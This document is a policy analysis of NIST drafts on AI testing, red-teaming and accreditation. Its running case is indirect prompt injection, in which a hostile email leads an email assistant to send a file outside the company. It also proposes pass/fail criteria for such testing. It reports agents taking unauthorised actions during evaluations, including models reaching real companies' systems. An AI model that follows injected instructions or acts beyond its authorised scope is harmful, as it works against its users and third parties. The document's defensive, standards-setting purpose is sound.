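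The latest of the evaluation drafts, SP 2400-801, came out on 24 November 2026. Judging by its title, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), it concerns uplift, or how much an AI system helps people do a harmful or useful task. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing people who have the system with people who don't, which shows what a willing user can achieve. The draft could therefore matter a great deal for criteria on biological or chemical weapons but very little for the email case, in which a hijacked assistant acts against its user. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

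NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it hands to private standards bodies. According to its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST plans to send the one on AI testing to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft and its international counterpart accepts it, NIST will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. This route provides the open comment that a limit needs, and the resulting standard would have the consensus status preferred under federal rules.

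The zero draft will not contain detailed instructions for any test, however, because NIST considers the field too unsettled. NIST plans a general framework instead, with methods in an appendix. It cites red teaming as an example of a term that people in AI use inconsistently, and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields.

The outline's definition of testing could also cause trouble. NIST defines testing as measurement by a specified, repeatable procedure. A program that sends ten fixed emails and checks the calendar meets this definition. A skilled attacker's improvised work doesn't fit it easily, although it could still count as evaluation, NIST's broader category. A standards committee could therefore prefer fixed attacks because they are repeatable, even though they are the easiest for developers to train against. The outline is more helpful on expiry, since it warns that evaluation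 results hold only for a time and that this limitation is especially strong for AI.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to red-team their controls on AI agents before deploying them, using both people and AI systems. It recommends using AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems, and leaves red-teaming for critical systems to future work. An older NIST draft on misuse, AI 800-1, also recommends red-teaming a model's safeguards. A purchasing agency could not use this advice to decide whether a vendor had attacked its own defences hard enough.

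NIST has gone further on threat models. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, with a separate index for attacks on AI agents. The taxonomy covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, so officials could use its terms to describe the attacker in a criterion. This partly meets a request IAPS made in 2024.

### Princeton's objection to single scores

Some comments on AI 800-2 are also relevant to red-teaming. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure an agent's reliability as well as its accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. Simply rewording a request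 could cause an agent to fail the task.

They asked NIST to recommend repeated runs, reworded inputs, and reports on the worst failures as well as the average. They also found that faulty answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, had made agents look worse at predicting their own success. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score on this measure improved. Unnoticed errors by a red team's judge would distort its results in a similar way.

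The Princeton study examined agents' reliability but did not test them against attackers, so its advice applies only partly to red-teaming. The case for reporting severity applies easily, because an assistant that leaks one file in a thousand attacks may be worse than one that adds ten unwanted calendar entries.

Whether to repeat runs is a harder choice for a red team. With money for 1,500 runs, it could try 300 emails five times each or 1,500 emails once each. Repetition shows whether the same few emails always work, which helps a developer find the fault. But 1,500 different emails would normally give a better estimate of the average success rate, so a team testing against a limit on that average should spend most of its money on new emails.

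The researchers at Princeton University also want evaluators to release transcripts of what agents did, because a final score can hide wrong charges or skipped identity checks. Because a red-teaming transcript contains the attack, NIST would probably have to show the transcripts only to approved reviewers and publish a summary.

### Keeping the test from the developer

The testbed that NIST opened in July 2026 could one day supply tests that developers have not seen. Outside organisations submit a private dataset and a task, and developers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models itself and plans to publish their scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. The testbed launched with three tests, all involving image analysis, and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but has no fixed timetable (NIST, 2026).

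In principle the university could submit its hostile emails as a dataset, and NIST could run them against every participating model without showing them to developers. But the emails would be fixed, so the test would not include an attacker who learns from failure. The submitted model might also lack the filters and tools of the product on sale. And if a closed model ran on its developer's servers, the developer could record the emails. NIST would then need a copy of the model or a contract that forbade recording.

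The centre's agreement with OpenMined could help a second team check results. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or obtaining a copy. NIST intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

With such software, a second team could run its own judging program over the records of the calendar test and confirm the six successes without reading an email. But the team could not tell whether the emails fitted the threat model. If an email mentioned a project that only a colleague would know about, the test would have given a stranger too much knowledge. A trusted person would still have to read the emails to check for this.

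### Competent testers

A criterion also depends on people who can run the test without harming anyone. In 2026, during security evaluations by the contractor Irregular, Anthropic's models got into the systems of real companies. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. A malicious software package from the tests reached a security company and 14 other systems.

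Writing in TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October that agents had taken unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. In about half, the actions affected an outside party. His company could gain from alarm about such incidents, but the developers themselves made the disclosures.

A mistake of this kind also makes the result unreliable as evidence. If a model attacks a real company, it may have ignored its limits, or it may have treated the company as part of the exercise it was told to expect. The logs may not show which, so a purchasing agency could not safely use the result to judge how the model would behave in real use.

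Laboratory accreditation is one possible remedy. NIST already runs an accreditation programme, NVLAP, which covers, among others, the commercial laboratories that test encryption products for federal use. Accredited laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence in testing. Among other things, a laboratory must agree with its client on exactly what it will do, validate its methods, control and record the test conditions, and show that its staff are competent. Assessors inspect its procedures and a sample of its work.

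Accreditation could have caught the misunderstanding if the written agreement had stated whether the machines should be offline. A laboratory that had to record test conditions would also have had good reason to try reaching the internet from a test machine before testing began. But assessors don't watch every test, and a laboratory with sound procedures can still set up one machine wrongly. Accrediting the contractor also would not have covered Anthropic, the other party to the misunderstanding.

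The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with the machines more directly. They advise organisations to limit an agent's network access to an approved list where possible and to route any connection it needs through a monitored gateway. They also recommend a structured risk assessment before testing, and The National Law Review adds that the test should start only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. An approved list would have blocked most of the internet even if both companies had misunderstood each other. It makes sense to require such controls whether or not the tester is accredited.

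Neither accreditation nor network controls would stop a laboratory from attacking badly. It could follow every procedure, send 300 weak emails and correctly report that none worked. In other fields, laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they all measure the same sample and an organiser compares their answers. An organiser could give several red teams an assistant with known weaknesses and see which teams find them. The organiser would need new weaknesses each year, because teams would soon learn the old ones.

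### Two draft criteria

Gray Swan's contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, shows how much these conditions can change a criterion. An agency in a hurry might require a score below 1 percent on the contest, while a more careful one could borrow the idea of the test and write its own terms. The times, dates and numbers of emails in the stronger draft below are illustrations.

| | Weak draft | Stronger draft |
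|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Attack success rate below 1 percent in the Arena | No success in 300 trials, or at most two in 630 |
| Threat model | The contest's | A stranger who knows the product and controls one email, but cannot see the user's request, wants a file sent outside the company |
| Attack budget | None stated | One hour and up to ten versions of the email per trial; the attacker learns whether each version worked |
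| Judge | The contest's | A program that checks outgoing mail, validated against human labels |
| Attacks | The contest's | Newly written and unseen by the developer |
| Renewal | None | Every six months and after any change to the model |

The weak draft is hard to apply. The contest is over, so a new assistant can't get a score in it. If the vendor enters a later round, different people will attack the assistant. If it asks the organisers to rerun stored attacks, the resulting rate will measure something different. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed on its contest rate of 0.5 percent but failed on the rerun, in which 2.5 percent of the selected attacks worked.

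It also misses serious failures. The contest usually required the agent to conceal its action, so an assistant could send the file, tell its user, and still pass. A low average can hide scenarios in which attackers succeeded, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. Before a rerun, developers that took part could train on the attacks they received.

In the stronger draft, officials would choose the 1 percent limit after deciding how much harm a leaked file could do, without using the Arena's rates. The trial counts follow from that limit. The attacks have to be new because the limit covers attacks of this kind in general, not a fixed set. Ten revisions of the same email are not independent attacks, so one attacker's whole attempt counts as a single trial.

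If the trials are independent, both rules are equally likely to reject a product that fails exactly 1 percent of them, but they differ in how likely they are to reject a better product.

| True success rate per trial | Chance of passing with no success in 300 | Chance of passing with at most two in 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |

A vendor whose assistant fails only one trial in a thousand would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time by chance. The longer test is fairer but takes up to 630 hours of attack, about sixteen working weeks for one person, compared with eight for the shorter test.

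The agency would have to choose the rule before testing. If a vendor could continue to 630 trials after a success in the first 300, a product with a true rate of 1 percent would have about an 8 percent chance of passing. Retakes would weaken the test even more. With five tries at the shorter test, each with fresh attacks, the same product would have about a 22 percent chance of passing at least once. The criterion should therefore require a vendor to show what it has changed before it can retake the test.

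Even with these rules, the arithmetic assumes that the 300 trials are independent, and ten people who write thirty attacks each will tend to repeat themselves. The agency could recruit more attackers and cap how many trials each one runs, though this would cost more.

The stronger draft also rewards a vendor for finding weak attackers. One safeguard would be to have the same people, with the same budget, attack a reference assistant that skilled teams are known to beat. If they hardly ever succeeded, the agency would discard their result on the vendor's assistant. The agency would also have to test whether the vendor's assistant can still do its ordinary work, because otherwise an assistant that ignores all incoming mail could pass.

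The draft's threat model also has gaps. It covers only one email and one kind of theft, so an assistant could pass and still delete messages, approve a payment or give in to an attacker who writes several emails over a week. A 1 percent limit may also be too high for a popular product, which will face many attackers.

If researchers publish a new technique in the second month of a six-month testing cycle, a system could go untested against it for four months. The agency could reserve the right to order an early retest, and a single confirmed success by an outside team would be a good reason to use that right.
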